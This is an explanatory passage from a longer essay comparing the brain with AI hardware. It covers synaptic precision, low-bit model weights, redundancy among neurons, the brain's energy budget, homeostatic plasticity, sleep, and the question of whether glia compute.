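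Other tests give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small networks memorising random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 bits per parameter in a small set of weights added to a trained model. The results depend on the data, the type of network and the length of training, so no single figure applies to all parameters.

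A capacity of 1 to 4 bits is consistent with the success of 4-bit weights. It doesn't prove that 4 bits are enough, because rounding could destroy some of what a network has memorised even when the coarser weights could store it. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a brain, which would be the information learned per synapse.

### Why learning needs finer steps

A trained network can run on coarse weights, but learning usually consists of many tiny changes. Suppose the permitted values of a weight are 0.02 apart and each training step should raise it by 0.0001. If the computer rounds after every step, the weight returns to its old value each time. If the computer instead adds up the changes in an exact copy, the rounded weight moves to the next value after 100 steps.

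Programmers therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights during training. Late in the training of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the program stored a 32-bit version of each expert weight, rounded it to 4 bits for each calculation, and applied the resulting correction to the 32-bit version. NVIDIA's 4-bit training also keeps its main weights in 32 bits. Adam, a widely used training method, stores two more numbers per weight to control the size of each step. At 32 bits each, the weight and these two numbers take up 96 bits during training, compared with 4.5 bits per weight when the finished model runs.

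Random rounding is another solution. In the example, the computer could raise the weight by a full 0.02 with a probability of 0.5 per cent, which gives the right change on average. NVIDIA uses this method for the corrections (gradients) calculated during training. A synapse with few levels could likewise learn by making occasional random jumps, but each jump would overwrite some of what it had stored.

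Synapses might avoid this problem by storing finer information that doesn't show in their strength. In the "cascade" model that Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed in 2005, a synapse is either strong or weak, but it also has hidden states that differ in how easily they change. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* describes how repeated strengthening moves a strong synapse into deeper states, where a single weakening event is less likely to make it weak.

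Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems*, developed a more powerful version, which they published in full in 2016. It resembles a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Liquid also flows slowly between the first beaker and the hidden ones behind it:

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

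Here uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ is the beaker's width and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. A new experience changes the first level at once, but the later beakers hold an average of older experiences and gradually pull the first level back towards it. If each beaker is twice as wide as the one before and each tube is half as wide as the one before, every extra beaker makes the slowest timescale about four times longer. Ten beakers can then cover timescales from one second to about three days.

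In this model, the number of memories a network can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew only with the square root. A network with 100 times as many synapses could therefore hold almost 100 times as many memories, rather than 10 times as many. If real synapses work this way, measurements of spine size capture only the first beaker and miss most of the stored precision, much as the 4-bit weights of a finished AI model lack the precision of the 32-bit copy used to train it.

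The hidden variables could be the amounts or states of molecules in the synapse, but this is still a theory. Simpler designs can also preserve memories. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) represents each synapse as the product of two factors. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* increases storage by adding dendrites, without making the synapses more complex. On a computer, hidden variables would mainly require more memory, because the slow ones need only occasional updates.

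### What low precision saves

Storing 10¹⁴ synaptic weights at 4.5 bits each instead of 16 would reduce the memory required from 200 terabytes to 56. The saving is proportionally smaller once the wiring is included. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of each synapse's target neuron would take far more space than the weights.

Computing with shorter numbers also takes less energy, because there is less data to move, and moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. The circuits can be smaller too, since multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the usual method combines 64 pairs of bits, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers combines only 16. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips perform four to six times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The chips still add up the results in a more precise format, because the sum of thousands of coarse numbers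 needs more digits than any one of them.

Low precision doesn't reduce the number of operations. A model with 12 billion weights needs about 24 billion FLOPs per token whether each weight has 4 bits or 16. Zeros are a partial exception, since a program can skip them. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) found that up to 51.5 per cent of the weights were zero in 29 models whose weights were restricted to −1, 0 and 1. But scattered zeros are hard to skip efficiently, and the paper used them to compress the weights instead.

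A brain compute estimate that assigns one FLOP to each arriving spike stays the same regardless of how precise the synapses are. On Blackwell chips, using 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would reduce the number of chips needed for the arithmetic by at most a factor of four to six.

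## How much do neurons repeat one another?

Removing neurons, unlike storing weights with fewer bits, would reduce the number of operations a computer has to perform. How many could be removed depends on how much of each neuron's signal is also available from others. To find out, neuroscientists record many neurons at once and measure how precisely their combined activity, known as a population code, represents something simple, such as the angle of a set of stripes.

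### Averaging

The simplest reason to have many neurons carry the same signal is that averaging reduces noise. Suppose N neurons respond to the same stimulus. The response of each has variance v, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation c, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is

v[(1 − c)/N + c]

If each neuron's response has variance v and each pair of neurons has correlation c, the average of N neurons has variance v(1 − c)/N + cv. Adding neurons shrinks the first term but not the second. If c is 0, the average of 100 neurons has a hundredth of the variance of a single neuron. If c is 0.1, the average has a variance of 0.109v, so 100 neurons reduce noise only as much as about 9 independent ones would, and 10,000 only as much as about 10.

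Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, used this reasoning to study why the spikes of a single neuron often distinguish two similar stimuli about as well as a trained observer does, even though the observer's brain could average many such neurons. They recorded pairs of neurons while repeatedly showing the same stimuli and found an average correlation of 0.12. At that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of neurons would be only 2.9 times as precise as using one. If the brain did nothing but average, nearly every neuron in a large group would be overhead.

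### Noise that a decoder can cancel

The formula is misleading because a brain doesn't have to take a plain average. Suppose one neuron's response is s + n, where s is the signal and n is noise, and its neighbour has the same noise but doesn't respond to the signal. Subtracting the neighbour's response, which is useless on its own, from the first neuron's leaves exactly s. Shared noise also cancels when two neurons respond to the signal in opposite ways. The difference between s + n and −s + n is 2s, while their average is only the noise.

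Stringer and colleagues recorded about 20,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of mice and used decoders, which are calculations that estimate a stimulus from neural activity, to work out the angle of stripes on a screen. A decoder that treated each neuron's noise as independent had a typical error of 2.3 degrees. A decoder that learned a positive or negative weight for each neuron had a typical error of 1.0 degrees on the same recordings. The average correlation between neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much they repeat one another.

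### Noise that no decoder can cancel

A better measure is linear Fisher information, which describes how precisely the best possible weighted sum of the neurons' responses can estimate a stimulus:

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ is a list of how much each neuron's average response changes when the stimulus changes by one unit, such as one degree. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of every neuron's variance and every pair's covariance, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. ᵀ turns the list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. The best linear decoder makes errors with a standard deviation of 1/√I.

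For independent neurons, the information I is the sum of each neuron's (f′)² ÷ variance. A neuron with a variance of 10 whose response rises by half a spike per degree contributes 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.025, which on its own gives an error of 6.3 degrees. A thousand such neurons give I = 25 and an error of 0.2 degrees.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, argued that only one kind of correlation stops information from growing as the group gets larger. They called it a differential correlation. It adds ε × f′ᵢ × f′ⱼ to the covariance of neurons i and j, which is what happens if all the neurons respond as though the stimulus were slightly different from what it is. No decoder can distinguish this from a real change in the stimulus. If ε is the variance of this shared error and I₀ is the information the neurons would carry without it, then

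I = I₀ ÷ (1 + εI₀)

or, equivalently, 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε. The squared error has one part that more neurons can average away and another that they can't. However large I₀ becomes, I never exceeds 1/ε. The table continues the example with a shared error of 0.2 degrees, so that ε = 0.04.

| Neurons | I₀ | I | Error without shared noise | Error with shared noise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.63° | 0.66° |
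| 1,000 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.20° | 0.28° |
| 10,000 | 250 | 22.7 | 0.06° | 0.21° |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 24.8 | 0.02° | 0.20° |

The correlation that does this is only about 0.001, because it adds 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the covariance of each pair and each neuron's variance is about 10. A correlation a hundred times as large can be harmless if a decoder can subtract it.

### Recording thousands of neurons

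A realistic number of trials is too few to reliably measure a correlation of 0.001 in a single pair of neurons, so researchers record as many neurons as they can and measure how the information grows with the size of the group.

Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) built a microscope with 16 laser beams and used it to record from five mice watching moving stripes tilted 30 degrees one way or the other. Bartolo and colleagues (2020) implanted eight grids of electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques, which had to look left or right. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) showed mice faint stripes that drifted in one of eight directions. Besides the experiment described above, Stringer and colleagues (2021) ran a second one with about 4,000 showings of stripes at angles between 43 and 47 degrees.

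| Recording | Neurons recorded together | Task for the decoder | How information grew |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | about 1,000 or more | Angles 60° apart | Levelled off in groups of 800 to 1,300 |
| Bartolo and colleagues | over 500 | Left or right eye movement | Much more slowly than the number of neurons |
| Kafashan and colleagues | 273 to 386 | Directions 45° apart | More slowly than the number of neurons |
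| Stringer and colleagues | about 20,000 | Above or below 45° | Kept growing |

In the monkeys, the average correlation between neurons was only about 0.001. When Bartolo's team removed the correlations by shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. Kafashan and colleagues got the same result in mice.

Kafashan and colleagues then fitted a curve of the same form as the formula above, with I₀ proportional to the number of neurons. The primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and they estimated that tens of thousands would carry 95 per cent of the maximum information about the direction of the stripes. On such a curve, reaching 95 per cent of the maximum takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half, so if 20,000 neurons carry 95 per cent, about 1,050 carry half.

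Stringer and colleagues found no sign of a ceiling. Their decoder could tell whether stripes were above or below 45 degrees with 75 per cent accuracy when the difference was only 0.34 degrees, and they estimated that this threshold would fall to about 0.1 degrees with unlimited neurons and trials. Mice do far worse in behavioural tests, with published thresholds of about 7 to 40 degrees. Even the few hundred neurons in one of Kafashan's sessions carried enough information for a threshold of about 15 degrees. Noise in the visual cortex therefore can't be what limits mice in these tests. They may instead use the available signals poorly, as Beck and colleagues would expect, or have a poor strategy for learning an unnatural task.

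### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the size and design of the experiments. Le and Wei (2026, *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*) point out that the studies that found low ceilings recorded about a thousand neurons or fewer and used widely spaced stimuli. In the example above, 1,000 neurons reach half the ceiling, so a researcher who recorded only that many would have to extrapolate the rest of the curve.

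The method of analysis can also affect the result. With more neurons than trials, the covariance matrix is very hard to estimate, so Rumyantsev's team first reduced each pattern of activity to the five dimensions that best separated the two stimuli. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, applied this method to simulated neurons whose information had no ceiling, and the results still showed one. Rumyantsev's team had checked their result with a regression that used all the neurons, and it also levelled off. But such a regression gives little weight to the weakest patterns of activity, where Moosavi and colleagues argue much of the information lies.

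Their argument starts by splitting the noise into separate patterns of shared fluctuation. Each pattern contributes

(size of the signal)² × cos²θ ÷ λ

to the information, where λ is the strength of the noise in that pattern and θ is the angle between the pattern and the signal. A weak pattern can therefore contribute a lot even if only a little of the signal lies along it. As the group grows, the squared signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons. So does the noise in the strongest patterns, which means that the information in them stops growing. The total levels off only if the signal lies almost entirely along these strong patterns.

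Moosavi and colleagues measured how closely signal and noise align in the recordings from the second Stringer experiment, which contained 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse. Their measure, an exponent γ, is higher when more of the signal lies along the strongest noise. In one mouse γ was 1.42, and information would reach a ceiling only if γ were above 1.86. In the other four mice, γ was also too low for a ceiling. For the first mouse, information grows roughly as N^0.52, where N is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons would therefore raise information by about 43 per cent. Halving the error would take about 15 times as many neurons, compared with four times as many if they were independent.

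Le and Wei analysed recordings from the same laboratory and did find a ceiling. They split the neurons at random into two halves and estimated the stimulus separately from each. The errors of the two estimates are

X₁ = δ + φ₁ and X₂ = δ + φ₂

where δ is the error that both halves share and φ₁ and φ₂ are the errors private to each. If these three are independent, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ equals the variance of δ. The shared error came to 0.82 degrees when the stripes could have any angle and 0.26 degrees when they stayed between 43 and 47 degrees. A tenth of the neurons was enough to give an estimate of about 1 degree in the first case.

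The referees of *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* question whether the private errors are independent. Other shared noise could affect both halves unless the groups are very large, and training both decoders on the same trials could lead them to make the same mistakes. The estimate of 0.26 degrees rose to about 0.6 when Le and Wei used fewer trials, so more trials might also have lowered the 0.82.

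The information in the visual cortex must have some ceiling, because the eye sends it a limited amount. Moosavi and colleagues accept this but claim that noise in the cortex doesn't impose a lower one. Over the range recorded so far, a curve that rises slowly forever can look almost the same as one that approaches a high ceiling. In both analyses, 20,000 neurons carry far less than 20,000 times the information of one, and any ceiling imposed by the cortex itself is higher than recordings of about a thousand neurons suggested.

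### One judgement or many?

Neurons can be redundant because they are copies or because they share an error. If ten neurons always fire together, any one of them carries all the information that the ten do. If a thousand neurons each have their own noise but share an error that comes from the eye, no single neuron can replace the rest. It takes many neurons to approach the limit that the shared error sets on accuracy, and beyond that point more neurons don't help.

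If the ceiling on information is inherited from the senses, a clearer stimulus should raise it. Kafashan and colleagues tested this by increasing the contrast of the stripes from 10 to 25 per cent. This clearly increased the information in the recorded neurons in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling also rose in three of those.

Neurons that add little to one judgement may still be needed for another. Kafashan and colleagues found that the most informative 30 per cent or so of the neurons they recorded carried 90 per cent of the information for telling two particular directions apart. For a different pair of directions, the same neurons carried only about 55 per cent. When they instead picked neurons for their usefulness across all directions, they needed about as many as if they had picked at random.

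Even eight directions are a tiny sample of what the visual cortex represents. When stripes fill the screen, every neuron signals the same thing, whereas neurons that respond to different places in a natural scene usually signal different things. Experiments with a single simple stimulus are therefore bound to exaggerate redundancy.

For one judgement, though, the overhead is enormous. An angle anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees, known with a standard error of 0.2 degrees, amounts to

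log₂[180 ÷ (0.2 × √(2πe))] ≈ 7.8 bits

where e is the base of natural logarithms. A computer can store that in a single byte, while the neurons in the example needed about 10,000 cells to come close to the same precision. The saving for a whole brain would be much smaller, because each of those cells also takes part in representing many other things. Nobody has measured how much smaller.

### What repetition does for a brain

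Repetition protects the brain against the loss of cells. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that people lose about 10 per cent of the neurons in their neocortex between the ages of 20 and 90. If 1,000 neurons with a correlation of 0.1 carry a signal, losing 100 of them raises the variance of their average by only 0.1 per cent. Whole areas of cortex can also carry overlapping information. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes two, MSTd and VIP, that both carry information about an animal's own movement. Inactivating VIP did not significantly affect the precision of the animals' judgements.

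Computers get similar protection with much less duplication. A standard code for computer memory adds 8 bits to every 64 and can correct any single wrong bit. Damage to a brain is less orderly, since whole cells die with all their connections, but the comparison suggests that protection alone doesn't require thousands of neurons per signal.

Repetition also makes the brain faster. A neuron firing at 20 Hz sends an average of 0.2 spikes in 10 milliseconds, far too few to estimate its rate accurately. A hundred such neurons send about 20 spikes in that time. If they fire independently and at random moments, the count has a standard deviation of 4.5, so it gives the rate to within about 22 per cent. A single neuron would need a second to do as well. In *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) proposed that the cortex works roughly like this, passing on noisy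 firing rates while the exact timing of spikes carries little or no information. Correlations between neurons limit the benefit. In *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) used simulations to show that even weak correlations leave much of the single neurons' variability in the group's average, making the average worse at following rapid changes.

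Le and Wei's analysis of the recordings from Bartolo's monkeys shows how much time a large group of neurons could save. To measure how well the neurons separated left from right, they used d′, the distance between the average signals for the two choices divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With 25 neurons, d′ was 2.3 times as high after 300 milliseconds as after 20. For a very large group, they estimated that 40 milliseconds would be almost as good as 300. This helps an animal that has to react quickly, but a computer can send the rate as a number without waiting for spikes.

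### Stable behaviour from changing neurons

Neurons often change what they respond to over days or weeks, even when the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed neurons in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly ran along a familiar track. Only 15 to 25 per cent of the cells that signalled the mouse's position in one session did so in any other given session. That overlap was still enough to work out where the mouse was.

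The activity of a large group of neurons can drift without disturbing the cells that use its signals. If 1,000 neurons feed into ten weighted sums, their activity can change in at least 990 independent ways without changing any of the sums. With ten neurons and ten different sums, there would usually be no such way.

Real drift also includes harmful changes. Michael Rule and colleagues reported in 2020 that drift in the parietal cortex of mice interfered with a fixed decoder much less than random changes would have, but still gradually ruined it. They calculated that a realistic amount of learning could keep the decoder up to date. Redundancy therefore makes these updates smaller and less frequent. A computer program's stored weights don't drift, so this use of extra neurons counts as overhead unless drift is part of how the brain keeps learning, as the model by Kappel and colleagues would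 allow.

### Why is it easier to learn with spare parts?

Extra neurons can also make a task easier to learn, as they do in artificial networks. Programmers often give these networks far more weights than the finished skill requires (overparameterisation) and can remove many of them after training (pruning). In 2015, Song Han and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet, deleted the weights closest to zero and trained the rest a little more. They repeated the last two steps until 6.7 million of the original 61 million weights remained, and the network was as accurate as before.

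This shows that 6.7 million weights are enough to perform the task, but not that a network of that size could have learned it. Training adjusts each weight a little at a time from a random starting point, and a small network has few routes from there to a good solution. A large network starts with many more random combinations of weights, so it is more likely to contain some that are already close to useful. Researchers can identify those combinations only after training.

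In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested whether a small network could learn a task from scratch. They trained networks to classify small images, pruned them, and reset the surviving weights to their original random values. Networks with as little as 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights could then learn the task about as well as the full network. With new random values, the same small networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. A small network could thus learn from scratch if it had the right starting values, but the researchers had to train the large network first to find them.

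The result depends on what the programmer removes. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in the same year that after pruning whole groups of units, they could usually train a network of the smaller shape from new random weights and do just as well. In those cases, the extra units weren't needed for learning. Pruning can also do damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers lost little accuracy overall but got disproportionately worse on a small set of unusual images.

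The brain prunes its connections too. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in human frontal cortex in 1979. He found that their density peaks at age one or two, about 50 per cent above the adult average, then declines until about age 16. An adult brain has therefore already lost some of the spare connections it had when it was learning fastest, so a designer might not be able to prune it as heavily as Han's team pruned AlexNet.

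## What do upkeep and sleep cost?

Neurons use energy to stay alive whether or not they repeat one another's signals. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body consumes at rest, and much of this goes on upkeep. A computer could probably omit this upkeep, but that wouldn't lower an estimate of the brain's compute based on spike counts, because such an estimate never included it. People also spend about a third of their lives asleep, but some of what happens in sleep is probably learning, which a computer may still need to do.

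### Where the energy goes

*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised Attwell and Laughlin's rodent energy budget after other researchers found that spikes in cortical neurons let in only 24 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum. Spikes' share of signalling energy fell from 47 to 21 per cent, and the share for receiving synapses rose from 34 to 50 per cent. Maintaining the cells' resting voltage took 20 per cent, and releasing and recycling neurotransmitter took the remaining 9 per cent. The neurotransmitter figure may be too low, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*.

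Cells also use energy for housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons. The table includes this energy use and compares the revised rat budgets with figures from *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025). White matter consists mainly of the long axons that connect distant parts of the brain.

| Share of total energy | Rat cerebral cortex (Howarth) | Rat cerebellar cortex (Howarth) | Grey matter (Jamadar) | White matter (Jamadar) |
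|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spikes and synapses | 60% | 28% | 70% | 18% |
| Resting voltage | 15% | 34% | 20% | 58% |
| Housekeeping | 25% | 38% | 11% | 24% |

The share of grey matter's energy that goes on signalling depends partly on whether researchers include the energy used to maintain the resting voltage. Howarth and colleagues include it, because a neuron can't fire without a resting voltage, and get 90 per cent. Jamadar and colleagues don't disagree about the biology, but they leave it out and get 70 per cent.

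The firing rate matters even more. The rat budget for the cerebral cortex assumes an average of 4 Hz. If the same neurons fired at 0.4 Hz and nothing else changed, the cortex would use less than half as much energy in total, and spikes and synapses would account for about 13 per cent of that smaller total. This happens to be the share Lennie calculated for human cortex.

Housekeeping is the least certain part of the budget. The budget's figures for the rat add up to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, but measured use is 33 to 50. If housekeeping accounted for the whole gap, its share would be 38 to 59 per cent instead of 25. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) cites an experimental figure of about 45 per cent, from blocking the sodium pumps in living brains.

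Engl and colleagues broke down the energy used for housekeeping by blocking one process at a time in slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats and measuring how much the tissue's oxygen use fell. The slices were almost silent, so signalling used very little. Rebuilding actin filaments, which give cells their shape, took 25 per cent of the oxygen, and rebuilding microtubules, which also serve as tracks for transport, took 22 per cent. Making fats and proteins took 18 per cent, and the amount used for proteins alone was too small to measure. These percentages are for quiet slices from young rats, and an adult brain may use less energy to rebuild itself.

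A recent model in *How energy determines spatial localisation and copy number of molecules in neurons* gives a much higher figure for proteins. It estimates that maintaining a neuron's proteins takes about as much energy as its spikes do, and that a few of the most abundant proteins each take about 10⁹ ATP molecules a second. Lennie's figures for human cortex imply a total supply of only about 3 × 10⁹ per neuron per second, which three such proteins would use up. The model's estimate for the most abundant proteins is therefore probably too high, unless its neuron is much larger than average.

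### Communication and computation

William Levy and Victoria Calvert argued in 2021 that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, about 3.5 watts compared with 0.1. They define computation as the process by which a neuron combines its inputs until it reaches its firing threshold. Communication covers sending spikes along axons and releasing neurotransmitter.

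In the rat budget, communication takes only 0.6 times as much energy as computation, if the 50 per cent used by receiving synapses counts as computation and the 30 per cent used by spikes, release and recycling counts as communication. The human estimate includes the energy used by long-distance connections, while the rat budget covers only grey matter, and the two also assign different amounts of energy to the same processes. The factor of 35 therefore comes from one estimate and one way of dividing the budget.

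Computers also spend far more energy moving data than doing arithmetic. Adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Placing the memory closer to the processor would save most of that energy without changing the addition the program performs.

### Why energy can't be subtracted from operations

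Carlsmith counts FLOPs for spikes that reach synapses, but none for replacing a protein or pumping out a sodium ion, so his estimate already excludes upkeep. If 45 per cent of the brain's energy goes on housekeeping, reducing an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 5.5 × 10¹⁴ would subtract upkeep twice. Upkeep could take 10 or 90 per cent of the brain's energy without changing his total. The energy budget affects a spike count only indirectly, when researchers use it to infer the average firing rate, as Lennie did.

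Estimates that start from energy are different. Carlsmith also calculates an upper limit from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information takes at least

kT ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at body temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A brain that runs on 17 watts can therefore erase at most about 6 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the maximum FLOP/s. Here it does make sense to subtract the energy for upkeep. Leaving out 45 per cent lowers the limit to about 3 × 10²¹, and using only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert assign to cortical computation lowers it to about 3 × 10¹⁹. Even the lowest of these limits is far above 10¹⁵, so the subtraction has little effect on the estimates that most people use.

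### Thinking hard uses little extra energy

Jamadar and colleagues report that a demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent, or less than one watt. *The restless brain* points out that Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues noticed more than 50 years ago that tasks make little difference to the brain's energy use.

The total change in energy use is small, but local changes are larger. The regions needed for a task use more energy, while a network of regions that is most active at rest uses less. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes animal studies in which mental tasks depleted the glucose in particular parts of the brain.

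A 5 per cent rise in energy use could also reflect a much larger rise in firing. If spikes and synapses use all the extra energy, their activity rises by about 8 per cent if they normally use 60 per cent of the total, or by about 38 per cent if they normally use 13 per cent, as Lennie calculated.

A person resting in a scanner still sees, remembers and makes plans, so the figure also doesn't show that 95 per cent of the brain's activity is unnecessary. Jamadar and colleagues list strengthening memories as another function of background activity, and cite a theoretical argument that a quieter brain would be slow to start a new task. A computer doesn't need to stay active to start quickly, so background activity that only keeps the brain ready is overhead, though nobody knows how much of it there is.

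### Keeping activity stable

Some upkeep does involve changing synaptic weights, because learning can make a network unstable. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is r = wx, where x is the rate of its input and w is the synaptic weight. A simple learning rule strengthens the synapse whenever both cells are active:

Δw = ηxr = ηx²w

As before, η sets the speed of learning. A stronger synapse makes the neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse further. If ηx² is 0.01, the weight doubles about every 70 steps, and the rule sets no limit on its growth.

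In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues found a process that could prevent this. They grew neurons from rat visual cortex in dishes and used a drug to stop all spikes for two days. Afterwards, a single vesicle of neurotransmitter had a larger effect on the receiving cell. In other dishes they blocked inhibition, which made the neurons fire more at first. Over two days the effect of each vesicle shrank, and firing rates returned almost to normal. These slow adjustments, which keep a neuron's activity within a working range, are a form of homeostatic plasticity.

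The changes appeared to multiply all of a neuron's weights by the same factor, so Turrigiano called the process synaptic scaling. If a neuron fires too much, weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 millivolts might halve to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The ratios between them, which hold what the neuron has learned, stay the same. Subtracting 0.2 from each would instead remove the weakest synapse and change the ratios. Later work suggests the multiplication is only approximate. In 2020, Andrew Hanes and colleagues found that the factor differs between weak and strong synapses.

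Scaling also seems too slow to keep neural activity stable by itself. Friedemann Zenke and colleagues showed in 2013 that simulated networks could become unstable unless the neurons responded to excess activity within seconds to minutes, while scaling takes hours or days. Real brains do restore their firing rates on this slower timescale. When Keith Hengen and colleagues closed one eye of young rats, firing in the visual cortex fell and then recovered within days, although the eye stayed shut.

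A computer could do the same with very little arithmetic. Multiplying 10¹⁴ weights by a factor once an hour takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, or 0.03 per cent of the 10¹⁴ spike arrivals a second at 1 Hz. A program could do even less arithmetic by storing one factor per neuron instead of changing every weight.

Artificial networks face a similar problem, and most large language models solve it by normalising their signals. A common method divides each signal xᵢ by the typical size of all n signals in a layer and multiplies it by a learned factor gᵢ:

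yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ ÷ √(Σxⱼ²/n)

Normalisation acts immediately on each input, whereas synaptic scaling slowly changes the weights. Normalising a layer's 7,000 signals takes about 28,000 operations, compared with 98 million to multiply them by one 7,000-by-7,000 grid of weights. Networks need some way to control their activity, but it can be very simple. In 2025, Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced normalisation with an S-shaped function that limits extreme values, and their networks generally performed as well as before.

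### Does sleep weaken synapses?

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003 that sleep makes a similar adjustment across the whole brain. They argued that learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, which uses more energy and leaves less room for further learning, and that sleep then weakens most of them.

Luisa de Vivo and colleagues, including Tononi and Cirelli, tested this in 2017 by measuring 6,920 synapses from the motor and sensory cortex of mice with an electron microscope. Some mice had slept, some had stayed awake naturally at night, and the researchers had kept others awake during the day. The area of contact between axon and dendritic spine was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep. Most synapses shrank in proportion to their size, but roughly the largest fifth did not. If those large synapses hold established memories, sleep could make room for new learning without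 erasing them.

However, the study compared different mice, and size is an imperfect measure of strength. In 2021, Brian Cary and Turrigiano measured strength more directly in the visual cortex of young rats and found no change after long periods of natural sleep or waking. Sleep can also add connections. In 2014, Guang Yang and colleagues taught mice to run on a rotating rod and found that sleep afterwards helped new spines form on particular branches of their neurons.

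Anya Suppermpool and colleagues repeatedly imaged the same neurons in zebrafish larvae, so they didn't have to compare different animals. They reported in 2024 that neurons gained synapses during waking and lost them during sleep, though this varied with the type of neuron. Most of the loss came during sleep that followed a long time awake, and little came in the second half of an undisturbed night. Weakening synapses therefore seems to be one function of sleep, but it can't easily explain why animals sleep as long as they do.

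### Learning while asleep

The main rival account is that the sleeping brain replays recent experiences to strengthen memories. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in the rat hippocampus that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again when it later slept. Much of this replay happens during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical stimulation to disrupt ripples in sleeping rats, and these rats learned a maze more slowly than rats stimulated outside ripples. In 2025, Hongyu Chang and colleagues reported that mice replay recent memories mainly in periods of sleep when their pupils are small, and that disrupting ripples in those periods impaired recall.

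The two accounts are compatible. Hiroaki Norimoto and colleagues found in 2018 that ripples weaken synapses in the mouse hippocampus but apparently spare those involved in recent memories. The brain could therefore consolidate some memories and make room for others in the same process.

The two functions would take very different amounts of work on a computer. Multiplying 10¹⁴ weights by 0.82 takes 10¹⁴ operations, or a tenth of a second at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if memory is fast enough. Replay is much closer to training. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program stored its last million frames and repeatedly learned from random samples of them, which used more computation but got more out of each experience. If the brain does something similar, sleep counts as part of the computation needed for learning, and a machine that has to keep learning may need an equivalent.

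The sleeping brain's energy use is consistent with a lot of continuing activity. In 1990, Pierre Maquet and colleagues found that the human brain uses about 44 per cent less glucose in deep sleep than when awake, but that in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, it uses about as much as when awake.

Even if sleep were entirely overhead, removing it would not reduce the FLOP/s needed to perform a task while awake. It would let a machine run 24 hours a day instead of 16, and so do 1.5 times as much work. A company can also train a model once and copy it, so each copy starts with the learning already done.

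### Do glia compute?

Glia supply neurons with nutrients, clear away neurotransmitter and insulate axons, all of which is upkeep. But some also respond to neural activity. Astrocytes wrap around synapses. Their calcium levels change when nearby neurons are active, and they can release chemicals that affect those neurons.

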